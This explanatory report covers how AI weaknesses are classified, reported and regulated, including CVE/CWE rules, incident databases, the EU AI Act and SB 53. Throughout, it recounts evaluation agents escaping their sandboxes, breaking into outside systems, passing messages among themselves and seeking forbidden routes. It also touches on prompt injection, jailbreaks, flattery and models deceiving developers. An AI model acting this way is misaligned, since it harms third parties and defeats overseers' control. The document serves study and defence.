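None of these sources systematically counts near misses. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a volunteer refused malicious code from the agent being tested, and the public knows this only because the institute published a report. A company whose employee catches a similar attempt usually has little reason to announce it, even though the weakness is the same as in a successful attack.

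Databases also miss events that victims never notice or report, and changes in reporting can look like changes in harm. Suppose 100 organisations lose data through an AI system in a year. Half of them notice, and one in five of those tells the public, which produces ten reports. If better monitoring later lets three-quarters notice, a database would show 15 reports, a 50% rise, even though the number of losses had not changed.

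The largest gap in the evidence is the number of systems that have a weakness and come to no harm. Without that number, nobody can say whether an agent with excessive permissions has a one-in-ten or a one-in-10,000 chance of causing serious damage in a year. An organisation needs that estimate to decide whether to spend its money on narrower permissions or on something else.

Rapid7's November count of open Ollama servers comes closer than most to tracing harm to a weakness, because Rapid7 first found the open servers and then checked how many showed signs of access by strangers. A similar count of agents with excessive permissions would be much harder, because permissions are usually visible only from inside an organisation.

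## Why do vulnerability catalogues miss them, and where can they be reported?

The two main public catalogues, CVE for specific vulnerabilities and CWE for general types of weakness, cover flaws in products, so they leave out most weaknesses specific to a single organisation. People can also report problems to the company concerned or to an incident database, but neither route suits a management weakness that has not yet caused harm.

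### How a flaw gets a CVE number

A researcher who finds a flaw asks a CVE Numbering Authority for a number. The authority is an organisation authorised to number flaws in particular products, and is often the product's own supplier. It decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, assigns a number and publishes a record that names at least one product. If the flaw is already public and the authority refuses or does not reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide, and can direct another authority to number the flaw.

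The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CNA may not accept or reject a flaw solely because it involves AI. It should normally reject flaws in products that were never publicly available, and it cannot keep a CVE number for a flaw that nobody discloses.

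Under the rule for settings, authorities should count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user makes. Ollama's server is closed to the internet by default, so an owner who opens it has probably not created a vulnerability that would receive a number. Ollama's Docker example is harder to classify because it opens the server without an obvious warning.

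The table applies the rules to weaknesses from earlier cases. The answers are judgements, not decisions by the CVE Program.

| Weakness | Family | Would it get a number? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that reads outsiders' mail can leak confidential files | Design | Yes, for a product with a demonstrated leak | EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has one |
| The retailer's engineer left an e-mail restriction off | Configuration | No | An authorised user changed a setting |
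| Irregular's test machines were online | Configuration | Probably not | The test set-up was not a public product |
| A Meta employee followed an agent's unchecked advice | Operation | No | The missing check was in a working practice |
| Nobody knew who could switch off the retailer's agent | Governance | No | No product was at fault |
| Someone tampered with the LiteLLM package | Dependency | Possibly | Authorities may count products that someone has made malicious |

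These exclusions make sense because CVE numbers are for flaws that many companies share. Thousands of companies may run the same faulty program, and a CVE number lets them confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. If one company leaves a test machine online, only that company can disconnect it, so a number would not help anyone else. A buyer who finds no CVE records for an AI product has therefore learned very little about how its supplier runs it.

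### Does the number belong to the model or the application?

In February 2025 the CVE Program published guidance on AI-related flaws, which CWE cites in *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*. The program's specialists had found the subject difficult, and the CVE Program (2025) recorded that January that a survey by its AI working group gave "surprisingly mixed results". According to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group also drafted a playbook on problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and told the board that most issues arise in applications that use models rather than in the models.

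The chipmaker NVIDIA similarly argues that a number for an individual model usually has the wrong scope. It also publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer. The opposing argument is that if 500 applications share a weakness because they use the same model, 500 separate records would hide the common cause.

When a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functions, the CVE rules require authorities to ask whether those functions can be used securely. If they can, each vulnerable product gets its own number; otherwise, one number covers them all. The retailer could have used its model more safely by checking recipients' addresses outside the model, which favours giving the application its own number. This test is harder to apply to a model with a hidden backdoor, because its users may have no reliable way to avoid the trigger.

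Another rule for prompt injection is that getting past an inherently imperfect filter should not count as a vulnerability by itself. A researcher who finds new wording that gets past a detector therefore usually needs to show a further effect, such as leaked data. By late November 2026, 32 vulnerability records carried CWE's prompt-injection type, according to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. This count is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because a record may carry a different type and many weaknesses never get a record.

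### The four AI-specific types in CWE

A CVE record can also carry a CWE type, which describes the kind of mistake behind the flaw. Version 4.20 of CWE, released in April 2026, has four types in its group of AI-specific weaknesses:

- poor detection or handling of inputs that someone has altered to fool an automated recognition system
- inadequate checking of a generative model's output
- failure to neutralise untrusted text that goes into a model's prompt
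- insecure inference parameters, such as too high a temperature

According to CWE's note on this group, many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software, and specialists still struggle to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. Prompt injection, for instance, is an attack, and the weakness behind it is that the application lets untrusted text steer the model.

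Version 5.0 followed on 28 October, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). It added 16 weaknesses, bringing the total to 956, and a way to record at which stage of an AI system's development a weakness arises. CWE's list of changes shows nothing added to or removed from the AI-specific group.

Some design weaknesses already fit an ordinary weakness type. MITRE's list of general weaknesses in AI products includes running with unnecessary privileges. CWE also lists this type as "excessive agency", a term from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an agent that only needs to read documents but uses an extension that can also change and delete them. The retailer's over-broad database access would fit this type, though it would probably never get a CVE number.

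### What the main AI taxonomies cover

Several organisations have built classifications for AI. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). MITRE's ATLAS describes how attackers target AI systems. OWASP has a list of ten risks for applications built on language models. In December 2025 it added another for agents, which Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) covers.

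The newest of these schemes comes from the research organisation RAND. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in the components of generative AI systems, from training data to user interfaces. Many can be only partly patched, because they arise from the data or from how models learn.

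None of these schemes sorts weaknesses by what must change to remove them, so the last two columns are approximate.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Families it mainly covers | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks, by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge | Design, dependency | Daily operation and governance |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Design, configuration, dependency | Accidents and governance |
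| OWASP list for language models | Ten risks in applications | Design, configuration, dependency | Who may approve or stop a system |
| OWASP list for agents | Ten risks in agents | Design, configuration, dependency, some operation | Management decisions |
| Alhajjar and colleagues | 31 classes of vulnerability, by component | Design, dependency | Authority and working practices |

Governance is the largest gap, because a classification of attacks, such as dataset poisoning, has no obvious category for a manager who allows a test to restart too early. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) criticises ATLAS for focusing on malicious intent and largely excluding failures without an attacker, such as a model that becomes less accurate as the world changes.

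Huwyler's alternative has nine domains, and he reports that it could classify all 133 incidents he took from the AI Incident Database. That result is weaker than it sounds because broad domains such as "misuse" and "unreliable outputs" can hold almost any incident without showing which decision led to it. His scheme includes shadow AI but has no domain for unclear authority.

Alhajjar and colleagues consider most of their 31 classes fundamentally different from traditional software flaws. This can be consistent with CWE's note, because they count classes of weakness, while CWE describes the reports that people make. A few ordinary mistakes, such as a missing access check, could account for most reports even if most of the possible classes are new. Developers need the longer list when they design a system, but someone checking an existing product can sensibly start with the ordinary mistakes.

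### Reporting a problem to the company

The quickest way to get a weakness at one company fixed is usually to report it to that company. Paradox.ai disabled its "123456" password less than two hours after two researchers wrote to it. Many companies invite such reports, and some pay for valid ones through schemes called bug bounties.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 AI vendors and found that 40% had a bug bounty and 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies, and under those policies, whether a problem was accepted depended heavily on its type.

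| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting a model to break its safety rules (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors' most common reasons for excluding a problem were that it had no demonstrable security impact (eight vendors) or was expected behaviour (seven). Five mentioned results that researchers cannot reproduce consistently. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The counts are small, and the study's data end in August 2025, so current policies may differ.

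These are reasonable grounds for not paying a bounty, since a company couldn't afford to pay for every false statement by a chatbot. They are weaker grounds for refusing reports altogether, and some vendors accept unpaid reports through a separate channel. The exclusions also cover the kind of harm the public sees most often. The study found that most public incidents involved unsafe content, while vendors concentrated on technical flaws.

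None of the problem types the study found in vendors' policies covers a missing approval step or an unclear chain of command. Outside researchers would rarely discover such problems anyway. Employees are more likely to know about them but have no obvious way to report them through a bounty scheme for outsiders.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

Some flaws affect several companies at once. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes coordinated reporting for general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard form, and companies would accept reports of a wider range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. A shared system would send each report to every developer or business it concerned.

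*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes a team that told several companies that invisible changes to text could mislead their commercial language systems. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. A coordinator could at least have recorded who had received the report and who had acted on it.

Such a system could also carry warnings about suppliers. Irregular's faulty tests exposed outsiders to models from three developers, and a coordinator could have warned all of Irregular's customers once someone understood the fault. The coordinator could not have helped during the months before that, when nobody had noticed the open connection.

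Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli proposed a separate database for AI vulnerabilities in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024). They argued that CVE and CWE suit fixed flaws in code but cannot capture problems that come from data or a model's changing behaviour. Each entry in the new database would have 15 fields, including the affected model, the root cause, a severity score and the available remedies.

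That criticism is weaker than it was, because CWE now has AI-specific types. According to its note, CWE describes insecure behaviour whether the cause is design, code, configuration or data. Severity is still a better argument for a new system, because retraining can make a weakness more or less dangerous after someone has scored it. But Fazelnia and colleagues propose four classes of weakness, which concern validation, data handling, learning and privacy, so their database would miss governance too.

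### What counts as an AI incident?

Once something has gone wrong, anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, while the OECD's monitor finds incidents in news reports. These collections accept failures that would never get a CVE number. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that they use different definitions.

Definitions of an incident differ mainly over events that nearly cause harm. The AI Incident Database includes them, and AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm, but the OECD's definition requires actual harm. When a volunteer refused malicious code from an agent during the UK AI Security Institute's test, the event fitted the AI Incident Database's definition but probably not the OECD's. Laws differ too. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, while California's also covers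 some deception by a model that raises the risk of catastrophe.

It is also unclear how to count incidents. Anthropic counted its six break-ins as three incidents, one per organisation. Someone else could count six, or treat the open connection as one continuing incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how to count harm from one model that many businesses use.

Classification schemes also differ, since some classify why a system failed and others classify the harm. Sidhu and colleagues consider this less serious than conflicting definitions, because a database can usefully record both cause and harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection, so a researcher who wants to count failures of authority still has to read the reports one by one.

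AI also has no widely used system for reporting near misses, unlike more mature high-risk fields. Such a system would need reports from people as well as automatic alerts. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. But even a near-miss system only covers events, so an employee who notices that nobody can stop an agent at weekends couldn't report it until something had gone wrong or nearly had.

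### Should there be a public catalogue of procedural weaknesses?

A catalogue could fill this gap by naming organisations and their weaknesses, as CVE does with products, or by describing types of weakness without naming anyone, as CWE does.

Naming organisations would put pressure on them to act, but it would also help attackers. If the furniture retailer needs eight weeks to hire weekend staff and a catalogue entry names it on the first day, thieves learn that nobody will read its alerts at weekends for the next eight weeks. Software suppliers face a similar risk, so they often get time to prepare a fix before publication. This delay works less well for a management problem, because a researcher outside the company cannot easily check whether the problem exists or when the company has solved it.

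A catalogue of types avoids most of this exposure. For example, an entry could warn that a fictional target in a hacking test may share its name with a real organisation. Any testing firm could then check whether its own invented names belong to real organisations before its next test, without learning which firm made the mistake.

Vague entries would be a bigger problem. "Poor oversight of AI" gives a reader nothing to check or change. An entry on authority to stop an agent could be much more specific:

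| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Nobody on duty has authority to stop the agent |
| Possible trigger | The agent misbehaves outside office hours |
| Check | Ask the weekend team to stop the agent in an unannounced drill |
| Change | Give a named person on each shift the authority and the means to stop it |

CWE offers a partial precedent in its groups for industrial control systems, which have titles such as "Gaps in obligations and training" and "Exploitable Standard Operational Procedures". But CWE treats these groups as informal collections rather than weaknesses, and discourages people from using them to label real vulnerabilities.

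Someone would also have to review the submissions. Participants in a July 2026 forum on software flaws discovered by AI tools described duplicate reports, false alarms and workloads that were difficult to sustain (CVE Program, 2026). A catalogue that invited complaints about every company's management could face the same problems, with claims that are harder to verify. A list of weakness types would need far fewer entries. CWE, for example, has fewer than 1,000 weaknesses after 20 years.

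Publishing a lesson does not ensure that anyone uses it. The SEC's order describing how Knight Capital revived an abandoned function had been public for almost 12 years when xAI restored old instructions to Grok. A short catalogue entry with a specific check might reach more engineers than a legal order, but nobody has tested whether a catalogue of such entries would reduce incidents.

Listing types of weakness is still much easier to justify than naming organisations, because it offers most of the same lessons at far less risk. It could also begin without new disclosures, because OpenAI's account of its missed warnings and Anthropic's account of its unverified test machines already contain enough detail for several entries.

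## Which measures reduce these weaknesses, and which does the law require?

Most remedies for the five families of weaknesses are ordinary engineering or management practices, but researchers have measured the effect of very few of them on AI systems. The European Union and California already require the largest AI developers to adopt some of these remedies, and EU rules for high-risk systems will make more of them mandatory from December 2027.

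The best evidence for a measure comes from comparing similar situations with and without it. Anthropic did something close to this when it showed the same dangerous commands to paid testers and an automated reviewer. IBM's figures linking missing access controls to AI incidents are weaker evidence, because other differences between the organisations may explain the link. Most other recommendations are expert advice based on how past incidents happened.

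### Design: narrow permissions and reversible actions

Narrow permissions restrict an agent whatever the model produces, and they are easy to test. If the retailer limits the order lookup to one customer at a time, a tester can confirm the limit by using the agent's account to request another customer's order. Making actions reversible limits the damage, such as a wrongly cancelled item, that the agent can still cause with its remaining permissions.

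Individual cases support both measures, but nobody has measured how much harm they prevent overall. Uber had given Fireworks access to one separate storage area, so the thief could not reach other Uber systems. Railway's 48-hour delay on every deletion would have let PocketOS recover its database quickly.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require that risky code from its models run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from the real one. It limits network access both at the virtual machine and at the wider group of computers. OpenAI is also restricting or replacing the shared services that its agents can still reach, because agents escaped through one. In August it was still developing automated tests of its protections.

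Anthropic had started a similar effort in April, before it knew of any break-ins. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and the break-ins happened there.

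### Configuration: checking settings before a run

A program on a test machine can try to contact an outside address before each run and block the run if it gets an answer. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model.

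Such a check finds a connection that someone has left open, as happened at Irregular, but does not stop agents that create their own route out, as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to have the model try to escape before the evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access.

These trials need many runs to find rare escapes. If a model escapes on average once in 5,000 runs, a trial of 100 runs has a 2% chance of producing at least one escape, while a trial of 5,000 runs has a 63% chance.

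Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. An instruction gives the model no reason to assume that a real website is simulated. The advice is sensible, but its effect is unknown. At the end of August, Anthropic was still rerunning its models under altered test conditions to find out why they had continued.

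The closest measurement comes from OpenAI, which repeated its hacking test under ChatGPT's conditions and found that attacks were much rarer. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so the result does not show how much the wording of the instructions contributed.

Reviewing past runs can also reveal wrong settings. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found several faulty isolation settings that models had used, although none had led to a break-in to an outside system. It is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

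### Operation: staged release with a tested rollback

In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small share of users, looks for problems and then releases it to more users. Practising a rollback beforehand shows how long it takes and whether the old version still works with the rest of the system.

A staged release can limit how many people receive a faulty update, but only if the developer measures the right thing at each stage. OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's flattery about three days after it began releasing the GPT-4o update. If it had held the update at 5% of its roughly 500 million weekly users for those days, about 25 million people would have had the faulty model. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group, which rated it favourably.

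The evidence for rollbacks is better because their effect is visible. For example, Anthropic removed unwanted behavior from Mythos Preview by returning to an earlier copy of the model. But a rollback cannot undo what users did on bad advice or retrieve data that has already left the system.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents often look for forbidden routes when the permitted one is blocked. The role of unsolved tasks in OpenAI's case fits this advice, but the link is only an association, since hard tasks also keep agents working longer.

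### Governance: someone with the authority to stop

OpenAI is extending automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule would probably have changed the decision to continue OpenAI's hacking test on 27 June, because staff who had found agents passing messages could hardly have called the alarm false. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and OpenAI might not have rated that one as severe.

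A rule like this also causes needless pauses. Suppose a company has 20 severe alerts a month, of which 18 are false, and its staff can clear 12 of the false ones in time. The company will pause eight runs, six of them unnecessarily. If each pause lasts four hours, it will lose 24 hours of work a month to false alarms. That may be worthwhile to stop two real problems, but managers facing a deadline might respond by classing fewer alerts as severe.

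OpenAI had not finished the reform in August. It was still defining who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It was also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert, which would cover the case of the retailer's mailbox that nobody read over the weekend.

The UK AI Security Institute stopped all its test runs within an hour of an alert, so a quick stop is feasible. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have caught the attack in time, but this is weaker evidence because the company already knew what the attack looked like. An alert also has no effect unless someone acts on it. Unannounced drills would show how long staff take to respond, and they cost little.

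### Dependencies: inventories and limits on suppliers

The inventory that helps managers find shadow AI can also cover models, software components, data and suppliers. It speeds up the response to an attack, though it doesn't prevent one by itself. When news of the tampered LiteLLM packages broke, a company with a current inventory could look up which of its systems used them instead of searching every machine.

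Limiting the data a supplier holds reduces how much a thief can steal. If the retailer sends a supplier 1,000 chat transcripts a day, a thief could take 730,000 of them after two years, but only 30,000 if the supplier deletes each one after 30 days. The retailer could then no longer study older chats. Mixpanel's breach, which never spread to OpenAI, supports this approach, but one case is not enough to tell how often such limits work.

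Companies can also use contracts to require suppliers to warn them of incidents that spread from the supplier's systems to their own. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking whether contracts with model providers and testing firms include such a requirement. That requirement would not protect a company that has no contract with the testing firm whose models attack it.

Anthropic's requests to its testing partners address a dependency weakness. But Anthropic asks for a commitment and describes no audit of whether partners keep it. A customer could instead ask for the result of the isolation check before each test.

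### How would anyone know that the reforms worked?

Neither company had shown by the end of August that its changes reduced break-ins. A few quiet months would prove little, because break-ins were already rare, at about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's runs. If that rate had not changed and runs were independent, the chance of no break-in in *n* runs would be

(1 − 1/23,500)ⁿ.

This falls to 5% at about 70,000 runs, so Anthropic would need roughly that many runs without a break-in to be fairly confident that the rate had fallen, and more if break-ins cluster in a few badly configured tests. Someone would also have to check those runs well enough to notice a break-in. A large developer can do this, but a retailer with one agent cannot and has to test each safeguard separately instead.

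### Which rules apply now?

The table gives the position in December 2026. The last column is approximate, because none of these rules uses the five families.

| Rule or standard | Status | Families it mainly reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Operation, with some design and configuration |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | All five, with the least detail on configuration |
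| California's SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Governance and operation |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published standard, voluntary | Design, configuration, operation and dependency |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Draft, voluntary | Potentially all five |

#### General-purpose models in the EU

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties of every company that provides a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. These duties include writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content. They produce documents and would have prevented few of the incidents in this field.

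The EU AI Act places stronger duties on providers of the most capable models, which it describes as carrying systemic risk. *Article 55* requires these providers to test their models against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the models and their physical infrastructure. The article does not cover who may stop a test or what a supplier may hold.

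The Commission could not fine these providers during the first year because *Article 113* of the EU AI Act delayed the provision on fines. Whether the duties cover evaluations like OpenAI's is disputed. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, but Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development.

#### High-risk systems in the EU

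High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The furniture retailer's agent would probably not qualify. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for these systems, which had been due to apply that August. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that many of the technical standards companies need in order to comply were still unfinished. The later date applies to AI within regulated products.

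The postponed rules include several of the remedies above. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. It also requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not help much. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these articles would have settled whether the retailer's support manager was able and allowed to switch off the agent.

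Providers must also have a quality management system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, it includes procedures for changes to the AI system, measures to secure supplies, and a framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The European Union's amended text requires a written agreement between the provider and companies that supply AI models, tools or services for the system. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

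#### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for how they manage catastrophic risks, including through internal governance. Each violation of their own framework can cost them up to $1 million.

The act defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the weaknesses behind leaked records and deleted databases cause far less harm than this. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only under a separate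 provision on models that deceive their developers.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. This is one of the few legal ways to report a governance weakness before it causes an incident. An engineer who knows that nobody can stop a dangerous test could use the channel, but a clerk at the retailer could not.

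#### ETSI and NIST

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), published by the European standards organisation ETSI, sets out 13 principles for securing AI. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Companies need not follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference affects several of the remedies.

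| Family | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Give the system only the permissions it needs | Build in the means for human oversight |
| Configuration | Assess the risks of new or changed settings | Keep a log of changes to system prompts |
| Operation | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs; be able to restore a known good state |
| Governance | Create, test and maintain an incident plan | Encourage staff to report risks |
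| Dependency | Keep an inventory; assess outside components | Ensure that suppliers follow the standard |

Governance gets the least attention. The standard requires an incident plan but does not require the plan to name someone who can stop the system.

The US equivalent is unfinished. NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, and took comments until 30 January 2026. In mid-November the project page, which now uses the name *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The underlying framework covers roles, authority and suppliers, so the final profile could cover all five families, but following it will be voluntary.

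### Does compliance produce safety or only documents?

Critics of compliance argue that companies write documents to satisfy auditors without changing their practices. Paradox.ai passed two security audits that missed its "123456" password, and someone bypassed xAI's review process for Grok's instructions.

Lowenstein Sandler makes the same complaint about records: "Logs no one queries are archaeology." ETSI's standard allows this, because it requires companies to keep logs but only recommends analysing them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It says the proof should be a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the trigger for intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

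Outside reviewers can also end up checking only documents, where they can find a weak argument but not a machine that someone has left online. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for the evaluator METR and describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

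Anthropic has since gone further and begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. The access should let the team compare what Anthropic writes with what it does, but it is too early to say what difference it will make.

Defenders of compliance can point to cases where documents helped or could have helped. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a second check could have averted Knight Capital's losses. Anthropic could find its six break-ins only because it had kept the transcripts of old tests. A written rule also lets outsiders judge a company's conduct. OpenAI's staff broke no published rule in June, but they would now break one if they left a severe alert unresolved for two hours and let the run continue.

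The criticism is much stronger against duties that a company can meet with a document alone, such as describing who is responsible for what, than against duties that an inspector can test. Suppose two companies have the same policy, under which the duty manager can stop the AI system, and an inspector asks both to do it on a Sunday. One stops the system in four minutes. The other discovers that the manager named in the policy left in the spring, a weakness the inspector could not have found by reading the policy.

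Nobody seems to have compared incident rates at companies before and after they adopted these rules. The EU's delay of the high-risk rules also delays the chance to make that comparison for the widest set of duties. Regulators could record incidents and the results of stop drills at a sample of companies now, as a baseline for comparison after December 2027.
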